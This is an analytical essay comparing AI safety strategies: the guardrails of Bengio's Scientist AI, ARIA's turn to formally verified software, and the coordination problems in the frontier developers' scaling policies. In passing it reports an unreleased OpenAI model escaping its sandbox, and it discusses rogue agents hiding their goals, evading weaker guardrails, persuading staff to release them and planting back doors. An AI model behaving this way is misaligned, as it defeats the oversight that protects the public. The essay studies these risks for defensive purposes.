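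Banks are another likely early market. Wiblin asked whether a less capable but more reliable Scientist AI might appeal to banks or the military, where a single bad action can be disastrous. Bengio agreed that early versions would probably go to such users, and expects reliability to matter more to everyone as agents spread. The argument is stronger for banks than for armies, because banks answer to a regulator if they lose customers' money. An army may decide that losing a battle is worse than an occasional malfunction.

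Patriquin quotes Andrew Nathaniel Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, on why companies hesitate to adopt AI more widely. Forde says people drive over a bridge without worrying because an engineer signed the drawings, inspectors check the structure, and a professional body can end the career of someone who gets the calculations wrong. AI has nothing equivalent yet. This supports the idea that many buyers would pay for safety they could trust. But that system relies on licences, inspections and penalties, so the demand in regulated industries comes partly from law.

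The market for such products is also still small. Patriquin cites a forecast by Precedence Research that worldwide sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will grow by nearly 500% to US$21 billion by 2035, which implies sales of about $3.5 billion now. Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, says his staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. LawZero's sales would therefore be a poor measure of whether the danger had passed.

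### Seat belts and oil tankers

Safer designs have competed with cheaper ones before. In 1956, Ford advertised its cars on safety and offered seat belts as an optional extra. Most buyers did not order the belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, as it had the year before, so the campaign may not have hurt Ford's sales, but it did not win the market. Front lap belts were standard in most American cars by about 1964, after states had passed laws requiring them, and a federal requirement followed in 1968. Many drivers still left them unfastened, and states began requiring people to wear them in the 1980s.

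A safer AI would be harder to sell than Ford's seat belts were. A seat belt protects its buyer, while preventing an AI catastrophe would mostly benefit people who are not the developer's customers.

Oil tankers are closer to AI in this respect, because people on the coast suffer much of the damage from a spill. A double hull makes a spill less likely when a ship runs aground, but it costs more to build, and most owners kept ordering single hulls. In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez*, a single-hulled tanker, ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. The next year, the United States passed a law that required double hulls on new tankers in its waters and phased out single-hulled ones by 2015. International rules followed in 1992, and double hulls took over the world's fleet.

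The switch to safer tankers came mostly from law, which had advantages there that a law on AI would lack. The oil industry could survive one disaster and 25 years of gradual replacement. Tankers also have to enter a port to deliver their oil, so the United States could impose its standard on foreign owners who wanted to trade there. A country with a large market could likewise bar foreign companies from selling unguarded agents to its citizens, but this would put no pressure on a military laboratory that had nothing to sell.

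## Protection: guardrails and hardened systems in a world with unsafe agents

Some people will probably run unsafe agents even if laws and markets work well, because a military laboratory has no customers to lose and a secret one can ignore a treaty. Protection has to stop those agents from causing harm. Its two main forms are guardrails, which check an agent's actions before they take effect, and hardening, which makes power stations, banks and other possible targets more difficult to break into. An agent's owner has to install a guardrail, but a power company can harden its own control room without an attacker's consent.

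### How a guardrail reaches a decision

Bengio and colleagues propose using a Scientist AI to guard another AI. It would generate the plausible meanings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a set threshold. Counting a violation of any one meaning makes the guardrail cautious. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent proposes to postpone an operation, the rule has ten plausible meanings, and the postponement has an independent 0.5% chance of violating each. The chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block the postponement, even though it would pass under any single meaning. The hospital could then ask a person to decide, or switch to a simpler AI guaranteed to stay within narrower limits.

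The guardrail should also reject questions that rest on impossible or extremely unlikely assumptions. The probability of harm under an assumption is

P(harm | assumption) = P(harm and assumption) / P(assumption)

If the assumption is impossible, the probability conditional on it is zero divided by zero, so any answer fits. If the assumption has a one-in-a-million probability and the network's typical error is one in 100,000, the answer is mostly noise. Bengio and colleagues worry that a very capable agent with conflicting instructions could exploit these unreliable answers.

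Proponents of Scientist AI classify guardrails as AI control, which limits an AI from outside, while alignment tries to build human values into it. They do not claim that this control would be complete. Further research has to show whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, particularly around an agent that hides its goals, and they expect strong guarantees to require limits on the agent's design too. A business that buys its agent from one company and its guardrail from another could not impose those limits, so the agent's developer would have to cooperate. The developer would also have to cooperate with their proposal to use a Scientist AI during an agent's training to generate stress tests and suggest safer changes.

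### Keeping up with the frontier

Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. In chess, a beginner can check that a grandmaster's moves are legal but cannot tell which harmless-looking move will win a queen six moves later. A guardrail less capable than the agent has the same difficulty predicting harm.

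This condition means that the safe project has to keep pace with its competitors. A company that makes a medical adviser can stop improving it once it is good enough for doctors, but a guardrail that is good enough for agents released in January may be inadequate for those released in July.

By Raschka's calculation, the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best closed models on the market. If a guardrail developer starts from that model and needs another three months to adapt and test it, the finished guardrail will be about six months behind the newest agents. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubles about every three months, and at that rate it quadruples in six months. The ability to predict harm may improve more slowly, so the fourfold figure is only a rough guide to the gap between guardrail and agent.

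The developer could close most of the gap by starting from a frontier model, as Bengio and colleagues plan to do in the short term. But a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to allow this or do it itself. The resulting model would also have learned by imitating people, and Bengio and colleagues fear that such models may have some human-like agency. They want to replace them with a Scientist AI trained from scratch before AI reaches human level. However, LawZero cannot afford even one training run at the frontier's scale, and it would need more as the frontier moved.

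Bengio and colleagues respond to this uncertainty with "anytime preparedness". They work on the rough and ambitious versions in parallel, so that the best available guardrail is ready whenever dangerous agents arrive. This is a sensible hedge, but that guardrail could still be too weak.

The capability condition may be stricter than necessary. Checking a proposal is sometimes much easier than finding one, as with proofs, and a guardrail can use more computation on each decision than the agent did. A weaker guardrail could also be safe if it reliably identified the proposals it cannot evaluate and rejected them. But as the agents improved, it would block more good proposals, which would raise the safety tax and give the owner a reason to remove the guardrail.

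Keeping up with the frontier is itself dangerous, because a safe project that does so always has a predictor about as capable as the strongest agents, and anyone who stole it could turn it into an agent with a few lines of code. The project's security would therefore have to improve as fast as its guardrail. A limit on training would help with all of this, because guardrail builders would no longer have to keep up with increasingly capable agents.

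### Who goes without a guardrail

A guardrail protects the world only from the agents that people put behind it. Imagine 16 careful developers, whose agents each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and four careless ones, whose agents each have a 1% chance. A guardrail removes 90% of an agent's risk. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Who installs a guardrail | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
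|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.5% |
| The 16 careful developers | 4.1% |
| The 4 careless developers | 2.0% |
| All 20 | 0.6% |

If the 80% of developers who are careful install an excellent guardrail, the total risk falls by only a quarter. Voluntary adoption would probably look like this, because a developer who takes catastrophe seriously is more likely both to test its agents well and to buy a guardrail. People who want to release a dangerous system won't buy one. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the less cautious the developer, perhaps because of competition, the greater the risk of losing control.

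Careful operators also have reasons to hesitate to use guardrails, and the main one is probably that guardrails block some harmless actions. If a guardrail blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, only 37% of 200-step tasks finish without an interruption. For 90% to finish uninterrupted, the guardrail could block only about 0.05% of harmless actions.

Because real dangers are rare, most alarms will be false. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a guardrail that catches 99% of harmful actions and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones will stop about 500 harmless actions for every harmful one. An operator who has looked into hundreds of alarms and found nothing may well raise the threshold or turn the guardrail off. This might even be in the operator's own interest, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

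The other reason is delay, because a guardrail as capable as the agent may take as long to check an action as the agent takes to choose it. If each takes three seconds, a 200-step task takes 20 minutes instead of 10. The operator can save time by checking only actions that are hard to undo, but someone first has to identify them, and a series of small, reversible steps may add up to something permanent. The extra ten minutes hardly matter for an agent that prepares a report overnight, but they could make an agent useless for trading shares or responding to an attack on a network.

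A law could require guardrails, but it would be hard to enforce against people who run downloaded models at home. Potential victims could also run their own guardrails. A bank, for example, might check every payment instruction it receives, whether it came from a customer, a customer's agent or a criminal's agent. The agent's owner wouldn't have to cooperate, but the bank would see only the payment, while a guardrail around the agent could check the plan behind it. Potential victims usually do better to make themselves hard to harm, which is the approach ARIA has now chosen.

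### ARIA changes its plan

The 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI relied on persuading the world's leading developers to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA gave up that plan in stages.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped a funding round shortly before applications closed. The round would have given a single non-profit £18 million, nearly a third of the Safeguarded AI programme's budget. According to ARIA's archive of closed calls, the winner would have developed the machine learning for a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow. ARIA had offered to pay up to five teams to work on their proposals for three and a half months.

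Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, which tests AI models, were consistent with this. He now expected many of the abilities that the non-profit was supposed to develop to arrive soon "by default", and thought ARIA would more likely than not reject every applicant. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?"

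Dalrymple wanted to broaden the programme's mathematical toolkit instead. His leading idea for demonstrating it was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which connections may reach a computer. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. The firewall could protect them without anyone rewriting the old software behind it. ARIA would publish the toolkit so that frontier companies could use it to train models that reason better about proofs. That would help defenders, but it would also improve the frontier AI that the programme was set up to confine.

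ARIA had planned a second round of funding for applications in which AI runs physical systems, such as energy networks, behind a gatekeeper. It dropped that round and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA says fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI, which can be used for both good and harm, might not become openly available. This matters for the original plan because a gatekeeper limits what people can do with a dangerous model only if they cannot get an equally dangerous one that has no gatekeeper.

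In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had taken over from Dalrymple as programme director, published the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. It moves the £18 million to the toolkit and again gives the pace of AI as a reason for the new direction. The other reason is that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", which led the programme to focus on making society more resilient.

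ARIA started with cybersecurity. Its call for proposals offered £20 million to teams that would build important software and prove its main security properties. Teams work in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies software for six weeks, an independent red team tries to break it in the seventh, and the team reviews the results and chooses its next target in the eighth. The last cycles end in November 2027, so a team that began in September 2026 has time for about eight cycles. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It reviews further proposals every quarter.

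### What the change of plan shows

The Safeguarded AI programme stated the governance condition its plan depended on, judged that the condition would probably not be met in time, and stopped relying on it. None of the other three proposals examines its assumptions about the rest of the world as openly.

The two reasons explain different parts of the change. Fast progress explains why ARIA stopped paying for machine learning that frontier companies would develop anyway. It is a poor reason to give up the gatekeeper, because models that can already write proofs would make a gatekeeper cheaper to build. The fading hope of consensus and the open availability of dangerous models better explain the decision to give it up.

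But the reasons also overlap, since faster progress leaves governments less time to agree. In November, Dalrymple already wanted to protect critical infrastructure, and the only reason he gave was AI progress. He argued that if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and results come faster in software than in power grids. ARIA might have turned to cybersecurity even if governments had been close to an agreement. The episode is good evidence that ARIA no longer expected the consensus in time, but weaker evidence that this was the deciding reason for turning to cybersecurity.

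The new plan is also less ambitious. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis described how the dangerous period would end, while Ammann's version is meant to deliver more secure systems and more trustworthy uses of AI, which could make a catastrophe less likely without ending the danger.

In exchange, the plan needs much less from everyone else. A consensus on gatekeepers might fail if one leading developer refused to join, but a verified firewall in 30% of water plants protects those plants whatever anyone else does. ARIA still needs the plants to install the firewall. It calls adoption by such users the programme's "ultimate test of success" and judges applicants partly on their ability to get their software into use.

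Hardening also depends on the companies that build frontier agents. AI writes most of the proofs, and a small checker can catch false ones whatever the AI's motives, but it cannot detect whether an AI that helped write the specification left something out. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they do not, defenders would lose much of the help the plan relies on when they most needed it.

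### What verified software can stop

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. ARIA gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Ammann supports this in a public letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), but argues that it still leaves defenders behind attackers. A model that finds bugs helps both sides about equally, but defenders must also install the fix on old systems that often cannot stop running. Suppose a hospital takes 60 days to install a patch. If attackers need 50 days to learn to exploit the flaw, the hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts that to two days, the hospital is exposed for 58.

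ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people write software, since a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone looks for them. In what it calls "pure cyber", an attacker can only send data to a program. If the program provably stays within its specification for every possible input, even a highly intelligent attacker can't make it violate that specification. This is an exception to the rule that a defence, such as a guardrail, has to keep up with the agents it defends against, because a correct proof about a firewall stays valid when a more capable agent appears, as long as its assumptions hold.

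ARIA pays for a red team partly because a specification may be incomplete. Logic bugs, where a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, show how easily this happens. A hospital's website can show one patient's records to another without crashing or causing a memory error, so a proof that it never crashes would still be true. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The company tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. That is encouraging for defenders, but however many logic bugs they find, they cannot prove that none are left unless someone writes down the missing rules.

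Proving simple properties can still rule out many vulnerabilities. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes most security vulnerabilities to memory errors such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes beyond the memory it reserved. Anthropic's proofs about 123 libraries address this kind of error, and the work also found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs apply to versions compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or laptops use, so the versions on most people's devices would need separate proofs.

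An attacker can also exploit flaws below the level that a proof covers. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, can add a flaw that the source code did not have. ARIA wants proofs to extend through the compiled program to the processor. But the official description of a processor's behaviour is often hundreds of pages of prose, which engineers would first have to turn into mathematics.

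ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. The rest involve such things as tricking employees or tampering with a supplier's products. Perfect software everywhere would therefore leave at least 60% of the cost. Perfect software on half of the systems that matter would remove 15–20%, or less if attackers targeted employees instead. But cost may be a poor measure here, because a rogue agent that wanted to shut down a power grid might depend on pure cyber attacks far more than a fraudster does.

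Ammann compares the work ahead to the year 2000 problem, when programmers repaired old software that could not handle the new date. The comparison is slightly optimistic about adoption, because a company that ignored the year 2000 problem could expect its systems to fail on a known day, while one that ignores hardening may never be attacked. Small hospitals and local water companies, which spend little on security, will probably harden their systems last. For these organisations, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends other measures that work sooner and on larger programs.

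### Threats that need no software flaw

Bengio and colleagues expect that a rogue agent might hack systems, influence leaders and public opinion, and pay people to carry out tasks. A provably secure container would stop an agent from escaping through a software bug, but not from persuading an employee to let it out.

| What the agent does | What verified software can do | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|
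| Breaks into a power company through a bug | Prevent it, if the proof covers that bug | The power company, which has to install the software |
| Tricks an employee into giving it access | Limit what that employee's account can do | Employers, through training and checks |
| Persuades voters or political leaders | Confirm which account sent a message, but not that the message is true | Governments, news media and online platforms |
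| Pays people to carry out parts of a plan | Very little | Banks and the police |
| Helps someone make a biological weapon | Stop hackers from turning off a laboratory's controls | Laboratories, health agencies and vaccine makers |

Biological weapons are probably the hardest threat to harden against, because nobody can redesign the human body to meet a specification. Defence has to come from early detection, protective equipment and medicine. If infections double every four days, a laboratory that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner finds one-eighth as many people infected. But a slow vaccine could waste that advantage, since at the same rate infections would double 25 times in 100 days, enough for an outbreak of 300 people to reach everyone in the world.

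The British government treats the two dangers separately. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that a £600 million package, announced in October, includes a new laboratory to detect biological threats and develop countermeasures. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) reports that £130 million is for AI cyber defence, about six times what ARIA is spending on its eight projects. This spending suggests that governments may find protection easier to support than restraint, since Britain can build a laboratory without waiting for China or the United States to agree.

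### A safe agent as the defender

If an unsafe superintelligent agent could attack in all these ways at once, separate defences might not be enough. Bengio and colleagues suggest that defending humanity against a rogue superintelligent agent may require a safe one. They write that treaties and regulation can reduce the risk that someone creates a rogue system but cannot remove it.

Designing a superintelligent agent is a surprising aim for a non-agentic plan. The first step is to find out whether such an agent can be made certain to be safe, or whether there is some fundamental reason why this is impossible. A Scientist AI would help researchers answer that question and, if it is possible, find a design. Researchers could trust its advice, whereas an agent with goals of its own might propose code with a hidden back door for its own use.

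That reasoning is sound if the Scientist AI is as honest as its designers intend, but the safe project would have to finish three steps before somebody else built a dangerous agent by ordinary methods. It would have to build a Scientist AI at the frontier, use it to solve a research problem that may have no solution, and then build the defending agent. A developer who doesn't insist on safety can skip the first two steps. The plan can therefore work only if the rest of the world slows down or the safe project has a very large lead.

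The defender might not win even if it arrived in time. Hardened software might let it hold out against a cyberattack by a more capable attacker. Against a new virus, it might need to be much more capable than the attacker, because vaccines are slow to make and distribute. The guardrail problem would also be most severe for the defender. Waiting for a check on every action could make it too slow to stop an attack, but without that wait, a superintelligent agent would be acting unchecked.

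Whoever owned an agent strong enough to stop every rogue system could probably use it to stop a rival country's army as well, and Bengio and colleagues observe that large imbalances of power between human groups have usually gone badly for the weaker side. A government that learned its rival was close to finishing such an agent might speed up its own programme or attack before the agent was ready. Other countries would see the agent as protection only if they shared control of it or could at least verify what it would do to them.

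## Whether mainstream alignment plans need the same coordination

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already sell general-purpose agents and intend to make them more capable. Their safety plan, which is the mainstream one, is to align the agents by training them to do what people intend, and to monitor them in case the training fails. If this works, customers get an agent that can finish long software tasks and respond to a cyberattack without waiting for a person.

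However, one developer's aligned agent does not reduce the risk from another developer's misaligned one. Suppose five developers each run agents with a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 9.6%. If one developer aligns its agents perfectly, the chance falls only to 7.8%. To reduce it further, the other four must hold back or lose their customers, or good defences must stop their agents. The parity argument is that the mainstream plan therefore depends on restraint, competition or protection, just as the safe-by-design proposals do.

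The careful developer's success could even undo the reduction in total risk. If its products make the other four developers hurry, and the risk from each rises from 2% to 2.5%, the total is back to 9.6%.

### What the developers promise if rivals do not follow

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company, regardless of what its rivals did, not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Anthropic changed this commitment in February 2026, and the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused alone, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

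The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. Other commitments remain unconditional, including protections against the use of Anthropic's models to make chemical and biological weapons.

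Anthropic's plans for itself differ most from its recommendations for all developers when it comes to AI that could replace all of its researchers at up to five times their cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. It recommends that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, including the developer's own chief executive and teams backed by the most powerful states. The developer should also argue that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic itself plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour, pursue ambitious security research and publish reports that outsiders review. It could do all of this without having a strong argument that the system was safe.

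Anthropic also promises to try to follow the stricter list if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. That is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, where each side will hold back only if the other does, but Anthropic would need a way to check on its rivals. Coordination would also make safety requirements easier to meet. Under the industry recommendations, a developer must protect its most dangerous models against the strongest likely thieves, but those need not include rivals bound by a credible safety regime.

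OpenAI's rules are stricter as written. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches "Critical" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

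A developer that halted would fall furthest behind its competitors when the rule on self-improvement applies. One sign of Critical capability is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months. A developer that halted for six months would then fall about six generations behind a rival that continued at that pace.

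When OpenAI announced the framework, it also said that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

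The clause makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can already get one unguarded model gains little from a second. But if two agents each have an independent 2% chance of escaping human control, the second raises the total risk from 2% to almost 4%, however careless the first developer was.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

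A developer can still pause alone for a short time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On the same day, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. However, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and its chief executive, Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

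### The safety tax on an aligned agent

Defenders of the mainstream plan can accept the parity argument and still claim that their plan needs much less from the rest of the world. An aligned agent does the same work as an unaligned one, so its safety tax is mainly the time and money spent on training, testing and monitoring. In the two-developer game, reducing the tax from 30 to 10 was enough to make both developers hold back out of self-interest.

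Dalrymple's 2024 formula gives an idea of how much this could matter. The most favourable version of his safe path was worth 0.66, so a player would prefer it only if they put the chance of a mainstream accident above about 34%. Suppose instead that all developers slowed down for five years to solve alignment, and meanwhile sold agents worth half as much as unrestricted AI. At the same discount rate, this path would be worth 0.89, which lowers the threshold to about 11%.

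That result assumes that alignment works at the end of the five years. If it still failed one time in four, the slower mainstream path would also be worth 0.66 and would lose its advantage. Nobody knows the real failure rate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes of "our uncertainties about alignment", even though he is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which would benefit if alignment were easy.

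The alignment tax also includes the time needed to get alignment right. The AI Futures Project's forecasters argue in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They do not expect anyone to work out how to align superintelligence with high confidence in just a year or two, even with AI's help. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and needs three extra years, the delay would be twelve times its lead. The tax on mainstream plans looks small partly because developers currently do only the safety work that fits between releases.

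### Defence by agents that can act

An aligned agent can also defend people directly. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. An agent can respond immediately to each move in a cyberattack, without waiting for human approval as a non-agentic system must. Even ARIA's verified software relies on frontier agents to write most of the proofs.

Using AI agents for defence is probably the mainstream plan's clearest advantage, but they are better at blocking attacks than at stopping attackers from trying again. An agent can keep an intruder out of a hospital's network. To stop the intruder from trying elsewhere, it might have to disable a data centre in another country. That would impose restraint by force, without a treaty, and the country's government could regard it as an act of war.

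The defence depends on how well the defending agent is aligned. A hospital has to give the agent broad access to its network, so a misaligned one would start with much of what an attacker wants. OpenAI's sandbox escape was a warning of this risk, because the model got out even though its developer was trying to contain it.

Theft is also a problem, because a thief would have to turn a stolen Scientist AI into an agent but would only have to retrain a stolen aligned agent for other purposes. A developer whose plan relies on its own agents for defence therefore has to keep those agents' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from the people it is defending against.

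### How long others would have to hold back

Safe-by-design systems also start behind mainstream ones. Alignment researchers can test their methods on the best models that exist today, while LawZero first needs billions of dollars to train a full-size Scientist AI. If the mainstream plan needed five years of restraint and a safe-by-design plan needed 15, a treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 77% chance of lasting long enough for the mainstream plan but only a 46% chance of lasting long enough for the safe-by-design plan.

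The two plans also need different kinds of restraint. Conjecture's plan works only if nobody deploys a powerful autonomous system before the slower design is ready. The mainstream plan needs rivals to slow down but lets them keep selling the agents they already have. Companies would accept this more easily, but inspectors would find it harder to check. They can see whether a data centre is running, but not as easily whether a company is using its newest model to serve customers or to design the next one.

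But the five years are only an assumption. In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. If the AI Futures forecasters are right, the mainstream plan may need restraint for about as long as Dalrymple's did. The case for a shorter period therefore depends on alignment being fairly easy. The more someone expects current methods to fail on superintelligence, the less difference they will see between the plans.

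### Six weeks, or two to three days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) describes how Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, such as publishing a detailed risk analysis, and uses competition to spread it. For example, Amodei asks new employees who joined because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few of them do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He says a "Race to the Top" does not mean finishing safe AI before others finish unsafe AI.

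This is competition for staff more than for customers. It probably works best for practices that are visible and cheap. A company can copy a risk report to attract researchers, but it has much less reason to copy a delay that loses it the market.

Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads, its lead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate, so he thinks this is a bad trade. In the example of five developers, the strategy reduces the other four's risk only if Anthropic's influence lowers it by more than Anthropic's speed raises it. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but nobody can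 observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

Amodei no longer relies on example alone. He proposes a law based on five principles:

- Companies assess the risks of their frontier models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit those models.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
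- Government and industry together pace the frontier.

He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes two main purposes for the delay: better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO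 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

The AI Futures forecasters estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. They point out that Anthropic is delaying one training run and continuing its research, so it can still improve its methods and existing models in the meantime. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal, which the forecast does not measure.

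Another of Anthropic's experiments could matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests that a law could set the wait at 60 to 90 days initially. Lifland gives these median estimates of the effect, assuming that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development:

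| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Repeated waits are more effective than postponing one training run because they slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. But these medians come from very wide ranges, and even the longest delay in the table is far shorter than the years of slowdown the forecasters want. They would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

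Outsiders also find it hard to tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between projects. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another commenter replies that if the public statement were a cover for racing, someone inside would probably expose it. The chance of a whistleblower offers some protection, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want stronger evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide it if rivals trusted them.

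### The bet against stopping alone

A commenter on the same post explains why Anthropic does not just stop. Suppose a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. If all companies slowed down together and the chance rose to 90%, each would prefer that to winning the race.

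The reasoning is sound for one company, but its premise can't be true of every company. If three rivals each believe that they are 20 points safer than the other two, at least two of them are wrong. All three will still race, each believing that this is the responsible choice. Companies can therefore end up in a race just by being overconfident in their own carefulness, even if none of them is greedy or indifferent to the danger.

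### Limits that rivals could share

OpenAI's leaders also asked for coordination on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI wants the limits to apply to all developers so that cautious ones are not left behind. The company says that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September and that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

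A shared limit needs a shared measure, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to commit not to cross certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI measures this loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76.

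Loss has one clear advantage over the computing limits in the treaty drafts, which weaken as algorithms improve. A limit on loss would account for that improvement, because loss measures how well a model predicts rather than how much computing went into training it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, which is a small sacrifice for coordination.

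Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to collaborate, but he objects to basing a limit on loss. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference arose after pretraining, so a limit on loss would have treated the two models alike.

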